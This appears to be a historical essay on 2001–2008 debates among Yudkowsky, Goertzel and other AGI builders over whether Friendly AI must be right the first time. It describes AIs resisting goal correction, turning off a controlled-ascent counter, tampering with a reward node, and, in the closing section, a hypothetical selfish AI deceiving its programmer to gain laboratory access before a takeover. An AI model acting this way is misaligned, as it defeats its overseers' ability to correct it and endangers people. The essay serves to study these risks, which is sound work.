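# AGI builders against the claim that Friendly AI must be right the first time, 2001 to 2008

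## What the Singularity Institute required, and who disputed it

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for artificial intelligence whose goals reliably benefit humans. Yudkowsky was the main writer at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that opened in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Between 2001 and 2008 the Institute held that the first AI able to improve itself past human level must have sound motives before it reaches that level, because nobody could correct it afterwards. Several people who were building or designing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and reason across many domains, disputed this first-try requirement. They wanted to teach an AI its values through experience and fix its faults as they appeared.

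*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of nearly 300 pages, was the fullest early statement of the Institute's position. It set out the case for the requirement and a design meant to satisfy it. Yudkowsky circulated a draft for open comment that April, and the finished version appeared on 15 June. It served as background to the Guidelines on Friendly AI, the Institute's recommendations to other developers.

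### Why the motives had to come first

The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that understands its own code can improve it, and so become better at improving it.
2. The climb from roughly human level to far above it may be very fast.
3. A superhuman AI with the wrong goals would resist correction or get around it.
4. Its motives must therefore be sound before it passes human level.

An AI designed for this kind of self-improvement is a seed AI. The nearest thing to a precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted almost entirely of heuristics, rules of thumb written as code, and some of these rules rewrote other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. Many of the rewrites crashed, but Eurisko discarded them and kept running. Although it had no general intelligence, Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a real, though tiny, risk in switching it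 on, because nothing in the design would have steered the program if it had begun improving rapidly. Eurisko is evidence that a program can alter its own rules, but not that the gains compound without limit. Yudkowsky based that claim on theory he had set out in a companion work, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.

He distinguished a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from human level or below to far above it within days or hours, from a soft takeoff, which lasts months or years. He had two reasons for planning around a hard takeoff. The first was engineering caution. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. The second was that he believed an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. The first reason could hold even if this prediction was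 false, because caution can justify preparing for an event that will probably never happen.

He also thought that waiting would make matters worse. On his account, when takeoff becomes possible depends on how much computing power the AI has and how well it rewrites its own code, not on how much it has learned about being Friendly. If development takes longer, hardware improves, so takeoff becomes possible at a lower level of intelligence and goes faster once it starts.

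The third step does not require the AI to be malicious. A supergoal is a goal held for its own sake, and a subgoal is one held because it serves another. In the goal systems that Yudkowsky described, if the AI predicts that B leads to A, and A is desirable, then B is desirable too. If the AI is certain that its supergoals are correct, any change to them would make them less likely to be achieved, so it has a reason to block the change. On a mailing list, a sceptic worried that a superior mind would throw off the goals its makers gave it. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that he feared instead that, without some extra provision, a system's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even where humans would find them stupid or wrong.

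Yudkowsky gave less support to the claim that a superhuman AI could overcome human resistance. He counted an unFriendly superhuman AI as a probable total loss for humanity even if its makers kept it in a basement, off the Internet, with only a text terminal. But he asked readers to accept this for the moment and left the question to a different body of theory, so critics who rejected the claim did not yet have an argument to answer.

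The conclusion appears in a table of assumptions that a cautious designer should make. Yudkowsky contrasted the comfortable assumption that someone can always shut down the first version with the rule "Get it right the first time", meaning zero nonrecoverable errors in the first version to pass human level.

How much this demands in practice depends heavily on the second step, the speed of self-improvement. Self-improvement and resistance to correction are enough to create a deadline, because at some level of ability the AI escapes its makers' control. Speed determines how long they have before that. If self-improvement takes years, there may be a long period in which the AI is capable enough to reveal its faults but still weak enough for its makers to fix them. If it takes a weekend, they must rely on what they built in beforehand. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could therefore accept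 that the deadline exists and still see little reason to finish the work early.

### Errors allowed and errors not allowed

The word "nonrecoverable" makes Yudkowsky's rule much less extreme than it would otherwise be. He thought programmer error "nearly certain" and did not expect anyone to write down a flawless list of values. He considered lists of prohibitions useless without a theory of how an AI would learn and revise them.

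Yudkowsky distinguished a failure of Friendliness from a catastrophic failure of Friendliness. In an ordinary failure, an AI does something harmful because it has a fact or a goal wrong, and it may later find and correct the mistake. In a catastrophic failure, the error destroys, disables or bypasses the machinery for finding mistakes, and the AI stops wanting to be Friendly at all. The design problem therefore had three parts. Content is what the AI believes to be good and how it decides particular cases, acquisition is its ability to learn such content, and structure is whatever makes it want to learn. Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably the hardest part in absolute terms, but anyone building a general intelligence would have to solve it anyway, and only structure was specific to Friendly AI.

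The basic structure was called external reference semantics. The AI stores hypotheses, each with a probability, about something outside itself labelled "Friendliness", instead of supergoals that are right by definition. It treats what the programmers tell it as evidence about Friendliness, much like a sensor reading. When a programmer says that an earlier instruction was a mistake, the AI lowers the probability of one hypothesis and raises that of another. Blocking the correction would be self-defeating, because it would cut the AI off from information about what it is trying to achieve. The stubborn goal system lacked this provision, which answers the third step of the argument by giving the AI a motive to accept repair.

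Yudkowsky did not think the scheme was enough. Evidence from programmers can change the AI's goals, but the scheme has no way to turn that evidence into changes to the code or to how the goal system works. The evidence also runs out, because an AI that understands its programmers well enough will foresee everything they will say, and a fully predicted statement carries no new information. He called the point where this happens the Bayesian Boundary. Beyond it, an AI has to work out what the programmers would say for good reasons, so it needs some idea of what a good reason is.

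He proposed causal validity semantics for this purpose, under which the AI regards itself as the product of a chain of causes, some valid and some not. In his example, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects the word, and explains that her finger slipped. From this the AI can learn that her keystrokes may differ from her intention, and that it should follow the intention. Next it learns to recognise decisions she based on false beliefs about the world, and later it looks for flaws in her moral reasoning. Eventually it can apply the same test to its own design and check whether part of its goal system exists only because somebody made a mistake.

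So the first-try requirement allowed an AI to start with bad values, provided that the mechanism for revising them worked. This was a far smaller demand than perfect values, but programmers still had to get the mechanism right the first time. Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI cannot represent the idea of a structural flaw, the problem is "unfixable", and that programmers must put this ability in place while they can still change the AI from outside. The conclusion that an AI with this structure could handle any moral problem a human could handle dated from April 2001, and he called it very tentative. He expected it to become more reliable once it had been around for a year or two and people were building research systems. The Institute had not yet begun coding an AI of its own.

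The critics said that nobody could design such machinery well without a working AI to study. Yudkowsky had also expected practice to firm up the theory, but he disagreed with them about how much had to be in place before the practice became dangerous.

### What teaching was for

Yudkowsky thought that, given the right structure, teaching an AI the content of Friendliness was essentially like teaching it any other skill, so the dispute was not over whether to program values or teach them either. Experience would supply the raw material for concepts, and the AI would sharpen them by applying them to test problems. He even allowed that someone with no theory of ethics, answering the AI's questions about hypothetical cases by gut instinct, might produce the same Friendly AI as an expert would. He stressed the "might" because, without some strong initial ideas about what to absorb, the AI could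 go wrong in several obvious ways.

The teaching had to be done in time, though: an AI must already have whatever prevents a given mistake by the time it is capable of making it. It needs external reference semantics, for instance, once it can resist changes to its goals and can realise that it has a reason to. Commercial projects with a serious chance of reaching superhuman AI were to put each structural feature in place one step before they needed it, along with the tenth of the content that provides nine-tenths of the benefit. A non-profit like the Institute could do far more in advance.

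Yudkowsky also described a safeguard called controlled ascent, for use if the AI's abilities ran ahead of its teaching. Its simplest form is a counter of improvements made without a programmer's approval. For example, a self-improving program might normally make about 1,000 improvements a day. If 50,000 accumulate without approval, the program stops trying to improve itself and calls for help. If the total still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The program checks the counter after every improvement because a fast machine can make many improvements in an hour.

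Yudkowsky recommended the feature for any recursively self-improving system, however primitive, but called it makeshift. It can miss a takeoff that consists of a few very good improvements instead of many small ones. A moderately mature AI may also notice that its self-improvement has been switched off and turn it back on, unless its own goals give it a reason not to. Even with a cooperative AI, he wrote, he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent. He regarded the arrangement as an emergency measure, though for someone who expected a soft takeoff, ordinary development would look rather like it, with programmers watching, correcting and approving as the system grew.

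### The critics and where they argued

Most of the argument took place on two public mailing lists, SL4 and the AGI list. Yudkowsky founded SL4, whose name stands for "Shock Level Four", his label for the most startling class of ideas about future technology. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000, five months before the Institute's founding. A former member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as an offshoot of an older list, Extropians, with AGI as its big subject. Yudkowsky said in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that discussion on the list usually favored advanced topics over the basics. The AGI list was for discussing how to build general AI. The two lists overlapped enough that Yudkowsky (2003) sent his reply to one critic to both.

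That critic was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who proposed a design but was not running a project to build it. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard recalled that his first article on the subject was mainly about the politics of safe AI and informally sketched a technical solution. His machines would learn to recognise human well-being and would value it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he also objected that the Institute had neglected the political process. Peter Voss came from business, and his company, Adaptive A.I., was trying to build a general learning system.

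Ben Goertzel was the first of the three to engage with Yudkowsky's ideas. He was chief technology officer of Webmind, a company building an AI of the same name, and from 2001 he and his colleagues worked on the AI's successor, Novamente. His disagreement with Yudkowsky predates *Creating Friendly AI*. On 24 October 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) told another mailing list that Goertzel had read his earlier document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and that the two had exchanged comments on SL4. They were putting off a fuller discussion until each could read more of the other's work. Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel seemed to be picturing a Friendly AI that grows in intelligence slowly and still operates within a human economy. He hoped either to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or to get him to agree that "it makes sense to overdesign for that scenario".

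The second option did not require Goertzel to change his forecast. Yudkowsky argued the following year that an AI that stays Friendly through a hard takeoff should stay Friendly through a soft one, just as a bridge designed for tanks will carry a minivan. He also wrote that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of a superhuman AI with power over billions of lives should count for as much as the certainty of a traffic-control AI with power over a few million. He did not endorse the arithmetic as a rule, only the point that planners should weigh stakes as well as odds.

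Overdesign is good advice if it takes little extra work and somebody knows how to do it. Yudkowsky thought it "may not cost as much as you expect", but conceded that a designer can always choose assumptions so pessimistic that the problem becomes impossible. A small team with an unfinished AI might expect more work than he did, since it would have to build safeguards for a mind whose workings it did not yet understand.

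Goertzel still took the work seriously. In an endorsement at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, he called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Praising the thinking did not commit him to expecting a hard takeoff or following Yudkowsky's order of work. In 2002 he published his own plan, which began with an infant AGI and a human teacher.

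## Goertzel's plan to teach values to an infant AGI, 2002

In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, a short essay dated May 2002, Goertzel (2002) proposed that programmers put a few very general values into the AGI's code and that human teachers add more specific ones as it gained experience. By then he considered a hard takeoff plausible, though he noted that people who expected one disagreed about whether it would take minutes or years. He needed values that would last after the AGI had rewritten itself many times and nobody could control it any longer, because he did not rely on a slow takeoff to answer the claim that Friendly AI must be right the first time.

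Goertzel thought builders had to know which moral systems tend to survive in AGIs that keep modifying themselves, and had to get their AGI to hold one they found desirable. He admitted that "desirable" meant desirable to him. Above all, he wanted an AGI to value human beings, because a mind far beyond ours might otherwise regard us as we regard sheep or ants. An AGI copied from a human brain would at least start with human values, along with human aggression and selfishness. Novamente was not copied from a brain, so its builders had to choose its values themselves.

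### Abstract values in control of concrete ones

Goertzel distinguished basic values, which are very general, from derived values, the particular rules that people draw from them. Nearly all humans value human life, for example, but they draw different rules from this about abortion and capital punishment. Since cultures with the same biology disagree so widely, he thought it would be foolish to expect an AGI to arrive at modern Western morality unprompted. A value that is basic for one kind of mind may be derived for another. An AGI whose basic value is life in general might treat valuing human life as one derived rule among many, roughly as people treat valuing cows.

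He arranged these values according to a theory of mind he had been developing since the early 1990s. Goertzel (1997) had named it the psynet model in *From Complexity to Creativity* and presented it as complexity science applied to the mind. He expected minds of all kinds to contain a structure he called the dual network, in which more abstract concepts stand above more concrete ones and largely control them. The part of a mind that handles "animal", for instance, would have a good deal of control over the parts that handle "dog" and "cat". Lower levels also influence higher ones, and Goertzel allowed that basic values draw some of their strength from derived ones, but he built his plan on the hierarchy. The theory therefore rests partly on a conjecture that ranking concepts by generality gives roughly the same order as ranking them by control.

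Goertzel planned to wire in the most general values at the top and teach more specific ones underneath. He rejected the simpler idea of programming in a list of moral rules because a complex, self-organising AGI might delete the rules or come to understand their terms differently, and nothing would stop it from removing them when it rewrote its own code.

### Values to code and values to train

Goertzel sorted his basic values into Easy and Hard, according to how easily he thought programmers could wire them in. The Easy ones included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns, and preserving old patterns that had proved useful. The Hard ones concerned life and the happiness of others.

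Two months earlier, *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) had defined a process P as a "pattern" in an entity X if P produces X, at least approximately, and P is simpler than X. A one-line program that prints a million alternating ones and zeros is therefore a pattern in that string. A machine can check this by running the program and comparing lengths, without knowing anything about the world. This is the sense in which Goertzel thought a newborn AGI could recognise its Easy values by purely mathematical means.

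Goertzel's account of one other value, that an AGI should keep itself healthy, came partly from practice. He thought that in theory an AGI did not need this as a basic value, since it could work out that its health served its other values. But when his team experimented with early prototypes, they found that they had to include it. An early system must immediately and automatically avoid using up all its memory, without first reasoning that doing so would be bad for the universe in the long run. He thought builders might be able to remove the value later. In this modest example, experience corrected a theory about values, and the lesson was safe to learn because programmers can restart a program that has run out of memory.

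Goertzel counted an AGI's own health among the things it could easily define and recognise, yet he also said that keeping healthy is not a very abstract notion. A value can therefore be easy to code without being abstract. He expected the Easy values to resist drift because he considered them abstract, so the fact that programmers can code them does not support that expectation.

The Easy values also do not refer to people. An AGI could create, collect and preserve patterns on a vast scale with no humans left alive. Goertzel later acknowledged a similar problem with a principle he called Joyous Growth, which tells an AI to maximise happiness and the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he wrote that a universe run on this principle was not very likely to include the human race. In the 2002 plan, human survival therefore depended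 on the Hard values, which he thought were more likely to drift.

### Human happiness, from infancy to self-modification

The main teaching tool was the PleasureNode, an object in Novamente that Goertzel compared loosely to the chemical and electrical signals that feed pleasure into a human brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase this node's satisfaction, which his team designed to rise when the system fulfilled its Easy values. Maximizing pleasure over a long period is difficult, and Goertzel expected the system to develop many subgoals with no obvious connection to pleasure. This resembles reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions bring the most reward over time.

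Human happiness shows how the plan was supposed to work for a Hard value. A newborn Novamente would have no concept of happiness, so nobody could write code that gave it pleasure when people were happy. Human babies have a head start because their brains contain a lot of circuitry for tasks such as recognising faces. Novamente had nothing comparable. Goertzel was putting off work on accurate sight and hearing for at least a couple of years because he considered it a smaller problem than the others his team faced.

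The order of work is the first place where the plan can fail. Goertzel himself pointed out that an AGI might reach superhuman intelligence in mathematics or weather analysis without ever learning to tell whether a human is happy. If the system's intelligence grows before it has senses, its teachers may have very little time to teach it about people.

Even if the senses arrived in time and the AGI formed a concept of human happiness, Goertzel doubted that programmers could find this concept in its mind and connect it to the PleasureNode by hand. Novamente spread most concepts across fuzzy sets of nodes and links and the patterns of activity they produced, so the concept would be hard to locate and the new connection might alter it. Goertzel also expected later self-modification to undo such changes. The programmers could not make the connection before the concept formed, and by then the mind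 around it might be too complicated to adjust safely.

Goertzel preferred to train the AGI. When it was around happy people, its teachers would use a control that directly increased the pleasure the node registered. He thought that after enough repetitions, the AGI would learn that happy people are valuable.

But several things occur together in such a lesson: a happy person, a smile, a cheerful voice, and a teacher about to give a reward. An AGI that has learned to value smiles may behave exactly like one that has learned to value happiness, as long as the only way to get smiles is to please people. This would be a silent failure, meaning a fault in an AI's goals that produces good behaviour during development and harmful behaviour once the AI is powerful. Yudkowsky raised this problem against a related proposal of Hibbard's in 2003, objecting that tiny mannequins could satisfy a learned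 test for happiness. Well before Goertzel's essay, Yudkowsky had also asked in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* how programmers might detect an AI that was secretly protecting the wrong goals.

The teachers may also be at fault. In June 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was to find a strategy that would lead another team's AI to a good outcome regardless of what that team believed at the start. Goertzel's training does not do this. If cruel or confused people control the AGI's pleasure, it will learn what they reward.

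Even if training succeeds, it is unclear what kind of value the AGI has acquired. If its supergoal is still to satisfy the PleasureNode, human happiness is only a subgoal, and an AGI that can edit its own code can satisfy the node faster by raising its activation directly and ignoring people. If training instead makes the AGI value human happiness for its own sake, the teachers' control becomes a way to change its supergoals. In December 2002 Yudkowsky argued that a self-modifying system will remove any such internal mechanism to protect its present goals. On this view the AGI would disconnect the control once it understood what the control did, and would keep whatever it had learned by then, including any mistakes.

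The last stage is repeated self-modification, when the teachers can no longer follow what the AGI is doing. Goertzel conceded that whether it would keep its original values was "anybody's guess". He guessed that the Easy values were more likely to last, and that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival" if suitable basic values stood above them. When Goertzel (2008) announced a speculative paper on goal drift, he said he had certainly not answered the question. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) still describes it as a challenge.

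### Why Goertzel expected Friendliness to drift

Goertzel knew that Yudkowsky also meant to teach an AI what Friendliness involves. He objected to making Friendliness the supergoal, and had begun to develop this objection two months before the essay. Yudkowsky had asked him to write about Novamente's goals, and on 8 March he sent SL4 a draft passage from the team's book on the system, in *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002). Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but its design included a MaximizeFriendliness GoalNode. Programmers could constantly feed activation to this node and encourage the system to treat its other goals as subgoals of it. Goertzel expected this to approximate the structure Yudkowsky wanted, but he was not convinced that the structure would stay Friendly.

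Goertzel asked readers to imagine an AI that modifies itself to remain Friendly and makes a small mistake, which leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It then uses this poorer judgement to guide its next modification. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point, and that the errors might build up.

Small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the goal, the chance that the goal survives n rewrites is (1 − 0.000001)^n, which is about 37% after a million rewrites and less than 0.005% after ten million. In Goertzel's case, the errors are not independent. An early mistake makes later ones more likely, although an AI that is good at finding its own mistakes might also repair them.

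The AI's concept of Friendliness could also drift without any definite error. Goertzel considered giving the AI a further goal of never substantially changing it, but thought this would be very hard to enforce. In Novamente, a concept gets its meaning from its links to a huge number of other concepts, and a major self-modification would change many of those. For example, if the AI's concept of harm changes, its rule against harming people changes too, even if the rule looks the same.

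Yudkowsky's external reference semantics partly answers Goertzel's objection, because it gives the AI a reason to look for errors left by earlier rewrites. Goertzel did not mention this part of the design in either text. His objection still has force, because a rewrite could also damage the error-correcting machinery itself and so cause the catastrophic failure that Yudkowsky feared. They disagreed about how likely this was. Goertzel wrote in May that nobody had a framework for estimating how likely Yudkowsky's design was to go wrong during self-modification. He supposed that Yudkowsky's intuitive estimate was fairly low, and said that his own was extremely high.

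Yudkowsky had said that February that he feared goals would be too stable. His fear is compatible with Goertzel's fear that they would drift, and he later combined the two. According to *What I Think, If Not Why*, an AI built with shallow understanding first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift in the process. Once it is clever enough to guarantee the results of its changes, its values freeze for good. If that is right, Goertzel described the danger of the earlier phase, and teachers have to correct any drift before the values freeze.

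Goertzel suggested continued contact with people as a possible remedy, though he did not claim it was a cure. Humans who often talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions of concepts, so an AI living in a community of Friendly humans might keep a human idea of Friendliness. This would work best in a soft takeoff, because an AI that rewrites itself thousands of times in a night would have few conversations with people between versions. The AI would also have to keep wanting human company.

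Goertzel's May essay added an argument from the dual network, which he believed was an attractor, a form that complex systems tend to settle into from many different starting points. In a dual network, abstract values sit above concrete ones. Goertzel considered Friendliness to humans a concrete value, but Yudkowsky's design placed it above more general values. Goertzel therefore thought that an AI that began with Friendliness at the top was virtually certain to go through "a total upheaval" as self-modification pushed its values into the dual network's form. He also thought that concern for humans in particular would seem unnatural to a mind very unlike ours.

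Goertzel acknowledged that little supported this. He called the dual network a hypothesis and claimed only that his objections were as well founded as Yudkowsky's arguments. He also classified Friendliness inconsistently. In one passage he called it one of the Hard values, on the same level as the happiness of living things, but in another he treated being good to humans as narrower than the Hard values and more likely to drift.

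Even if Goertzel was right about the attractor, his plan has a larger problem. His hierarchy derives being good to humans from higher values, so the AGI has reason to keep that value only while it follows from them. The values at the very top are about patterns. The structure may well be more durable than Yudkowsky's, but it best protects the values that matter least to human survival.

In September 2000 Yudkowsky had noted a related weakness in his own scheme. He pointed out that most tasks do not depend on an AI's supergoal, since the best way to play chess is the same for a Friendly AI and a hostile one. The AI would therefore keep learning about its subgoals while Friendliness itself stayed "crystalline and brittle". Teaching the content of Friendliness through many cases, as both men proposed, would help with this but would not stop the drift that Goertzel described.

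### Yudkowsky's reply about categories and events

On 6 May, Yudkowsky (2002) replied briefly on SL4 in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, which he said was not a complete commentary. He argued that Goertzel had conflated category structure with event structure in claiming that higher elements of the dual network are more abstract. Category structure covers which things are kinds of other things: a rocking chair is a kind of chair, which is a kind of furniture. Event structure is about what leads to what, including how goals relate to subgoals. For example, someone might study mathematics, which is very abstract, in order to build a particular bridge. Building the bridge is the more concrete goal, but it controls the study of mathematics.

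Yudkowsky added that human goals tend to centre on basic-level categories, which lie between the very abstract and the very concrete. These are the most general categories that people can still picture and whose members they handle with the same movements. Chairs are an example, since most people can picture one and know how to sit on it, but furniture is too general to call up a single picture. He thought that much of the content of Friendliness was already at this level for humans, and that an AI might come to see it the same way, partly with its programmers' help. Even if the content stayed highly abstract, he saw no great difficulty in keeping it stable, provided the AI had feedback from experience and known relations between the abstract categories and more concrete ones. The feedback could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

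The distinction between categories and events answers part of Goertzel's argument well. A general concept can include a specific one without the general value controlling the specific value. Goertzel therefore needed separate evidence that a mind's most general values control its more specific ones, and he had offered little beyond his theory and his sense that this structure appears throughout mind and nature.

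The reply gives much less reason to think that Friendliness would last. Basic-level categories depend on a creature's senses and movements, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, so an AI with a different body or none might form different categories. He did not explain how feedback would keep working after the AI had surpassed its teachers. His yes/no button also resembles Goertzel's pleasure control and has a similar weakness, since an AI may learn what makes the programmer press "yes" instead of what is Friendly. Both men thought an AI would learn its concepts. Yudkowsky had written that "concepts are learned" in a paper that SL4 members were discussing that April. The two men still disagreed about which values should rank highest, and neither had a working AGI on which to test his answer.

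### Goal stability and the weather

Three days earlier they had argued about whether anyone could settle such questions in advance. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted and answered on 3 May, Goertzel said that predicting the stability of a complex system from first principles is very hard, and that intuitions about it are probably wrong. He compared goal systems to the weather. Informal arguments about the stability of weather systems were popular until the 1970s, when Edward Lorenz's older work on chaos became widely known. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow until they change the whole outcome. Even with this knowledge, Goertzel added, nobody could predict the stability of a given weather system in detail. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would begin only when researchers could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

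Yudkowsky objected to comparing a Friendly AI to the weather, because the AI has aims, makes choices and tries to improve itself. He argued that somebody who sees only random drift will overlook the forces that make self-improvement more than drift, and so will be unable to build them. He also warned against relying on the AI's intelligence to make it good, because moral arguments affect an AI only if its makers have built it to respond to them. Nor could the makers rely on comparisons with humans, tools or weather, because each assumes behaviour that somebody would first have to create.

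He was right that an unpredictable system can still have predictable features. Nobody can forecast next month's weather hour by hour, but a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees all month because it measures each departure and corrects it. A mind that checks its goals might do something similar. But a self-modifying AI can also rewrite the part of itself that makes the corrections, and Yudkowsky's message contained no method for preserving that part. In a 2004 conversation Yudkowsky stated the requirement more exactly. He said that an AI's effects on the outside world will always be uncertain, but that it might preserve a fixed property, or invariant, by creating only new versions of itself that it can prove will keep that property. This would answer the weather comparison if somebody could find the right invariant and a way to carry out the proofs.

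Goertzel's point about prediction is strong against anyone who claims to know that a design will stay Friendly. It also counts against his own essay. He ranked values by how well they would survive, which is a forecast of stability from first principles, the kind he had told Yudkowsky not to trust. He admitted this when he called his remarks "speculations and intuitions". But uncertainty about a design does not justify going without one. If builders cannot predict how an AGI's goals will change, they have a greater need for safeguards that do not depend on a detailed prediction, such as error correction and limits on unsupervised self-modification.

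Unpredictability is a stronger argument against letting an AGI modify itself beyond human control than for it. If nobody can tell whether good values will survive, and a failure would be permanent, that is a reason to wait. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion two years later. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists building a self-modifying system that does not maintain a fixed target among the easy ways to wipe out humanity. Goertzel agreed in 2002 that people could only guess whether good values would survive, but he set no test that an AGI's values had to pass before its makers let it continue. His argument needed such a test, because uncertainty alone is as good a reason to stop as to start.

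The objection is much weaker against building the chimpanzee-level AI that Goertzel wanted to study, provided that it stays at that level. But his comparison also implies a limit on what such a study could establish. Meteorologists have learned a lot about how storms form from decades of observation, yet they still can't predict where one will be in a year. Experiments on a weak AGI could likewise reveal common faults, such as the memory problem found in the prototypes, but they could not directly test whether its values would survive rewrites by a far more capable successor, because the weaker system could not make those rewrites.

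## Whether builders can learn safety as they go: Goertzel and Yudkowsky, 2002 to 2003

Goertzel's plan depended on the AGI learning values from its teachers, and on the teachers learning how values behave in an artificial mind by watching the AGI. In March 2002 he wrote on the SL4 mailing list that settling whether Friendliness would last in Novamente required a subtle understanding of the system's dynamics, which his team was "very far from having". He expected to gain this understanding by building the system. Yudkowsky objected that builders can hold mistaken ideas that a young AGI's behaviour will never correct. In early 2003 he challenged Goertzel to find the danger in a design simple enough to write on one line.

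### The time available for teaching

On 23 June 2002, Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued on SL4 about whether an AGI would understand people fairly well before it could improve itself very much. If it did, its teachers would have time to teach it.

Goertzel thought an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could rewrite its own code to become vastly more intelligent. He argued that programming takes complex inference, which is why most people can't do it, while ordinary language takes broad knowledge but mostly simple thinking. The AI only had to communicate acceptably and ask questions about unfamiliar subjects, not pass for a human.

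Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand code before human language, which he described as "located in another galaxy" compared with source code. An AI can experiment with code quickly, without knowing anything about the outside world, and it can find its own solutions instead of the human ones. Human language refers to things the AI has never encountered and uses concepts shaped by senses it may not have.

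Goertzel and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different skills. Yudkowsky's reasons concern code in general, but Goertzel's claim was about redesigning a mind, which is much harder than ordinary programming. An AI could program competently for years without knowing how to make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky's reasons therefore do not rule out a teaching period, though Goertzel's reasons do not show how long it would last.

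Goertzel also expected the AGI to absorb ways of thinking that its teachers could not put into words. Students learn to prove theorems largely by reading proofs and asking questions, because textbooks seldom state the strategies, and programmers learn by reading other people's code. Yudkowsky asked which algorithms would make this possible, and predicted that nothing would happen unless Goertzel knew them in advance. Goertzel said he had a fairly detailed idea of how Novamente would do it, by applying its general mechanism for learning procedures to abstract thinking instead of physical movement.

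This is a reasonable account of how an AGI might learn skills, but it is less reassuring about values. A student who misunderstands proof will find out because the proofs fail. But if the student misunderstands what the teacher cares about, the work may still get full marks, and the mistake may not show until the teacher stops marking.

### Whether builders need a theory first

The argument about method peaked on the AGI list in early 2003, when Yudkowsky wrote out what he took to be Goertzel's position and invited corrections. According to this summary, Goertzel believed that programmers as well as AIs learn about AI morality from experience. He thought nobody could realistically work out an elaborate theory beforehand, and that an informal, intuitive one was enough to get started. The really difficult part, in this view, was making an AI at all, and anyone who managed that would learn from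 it how to make the AI moral.

Goertzel replied that this was almost a good summary, but that it left out his uncertainty. He was not at all sure that an informal theory would be enough for the programmers to build an AGI that developed in ways good for humans and AGIs. As they worked, they might find that they needed a systematic theory of AGI morality to proceed safely. For the moment, he thought it unclear whether they needed one, or whether anyone could formulate one with the knowledge then available.

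Goertzel expected to learn by experimenting with AGI systems. He contrasted himself with Shane Legg, another member of the list, who was more optimistic about learning from mathematics alone. Goertzel thought mathematical theory would become really useful only when it developed alongside practical work.

Yudkowsky answered that Goertzel was still relying on experience to tell him whether he needed a theory, which he could not know without one. The worst thing about having no model, he wrote, is that you can't work out how dangerous it is to have no model. Goertzel might have to learn more about AGI before a theory felt necessary, but he could decide immediately that it was prudent to develop one. Yudkowsky added that he had originally expected his own theory to show that AI development was hard to get badly wrong, which would have let him relax or work on ordinary AI.

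Yudkowsky's claim that people need a theory to discover that they need one is false as a general rule. Nineteenth-century engineers learned from exploding boilers that they did not understand boilers well enough. But those explosions were obvious, and many engineers survived to study the wreckage. The claim holds only where failures are hidden or nobody survives them, so Yudkowsky had to show that AGI was such a case.

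### The selfish AI that learns to cooperate

Yudkowsky argued that some basic errors cause what he called a silent catastrophic failure. These errors lead a programmer to expect exactly what the flawed AI will do, so the AI behaves as expected until it is too late. Once it is superintelligent, it wipes out humanity as a side effect of something else.

Yudkowsky gave the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AGI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. The programmer therefore builds an absolutely selfish AI. He tells the AI, which depends on him for most of its information, that cooperation serves its interests, and he punishes it when it fails to cooperate. The AI begins to behave well because this really is its best strategy, and the programmer sees his theory working.

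Later the AI becomes clever enough to notice both mistakes. It would gain more by turning humans into computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) than by trading with them, and its intelligence can rise far faster than the programmer thinks. By then it understands deception, because the programmer could not explain why selfish agents cooperate without explaining how they cheat. So it invents a plausible theory of how humans and AIs will grow rich together, and tells the programmer this is its current thinking. Since he expects something about as clever as Einstein, it offers to design a much better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with protein synthesis. In Yudkowsky's version, the solar system is pure computronium a year later. He thought it would take much less time, but said a year because Goertzel expected slower growth.

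The early part of the story matters most, because the young AI cooperates out of self-interest and has nothing to hide. Even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong at this stage, and by the time there is a lie to detect, the AI may be able to avoid detection. The programmer built a selfish AI because he thought selfishness was enough, and for the same reason he sees no need to test whether it cares about anyone else.

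The example is weaker evidence of how often this would happen. Yudkowsky gave his programmer an unusually bad theory of morality, and the example also depends on the second mistake. A programmer who thought that intelligence might rise suddenly would have more reason to worry about the AI's motives and to deny it the laboratory. Goertzel did not share the programmer's faith in selfishness, since he wanted his AGI to value human beings.

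Goertzel accepted that a silent failure was clearly possible, but said that nothing he had read by Yudkowsky led to even a rough, intuitive estimate of its probability. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could prove such a thing formally, because it depended on the kinds of mistake humans tend to make, and that every error about AI morality he had come across could be extrapolated to a silent failure. That is weak evidence, because he did the extrapolating himself, using the theory that Goertzel doubted, though the lack of an estimate did not make the danger small.

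### What a hundred clean tests are worth

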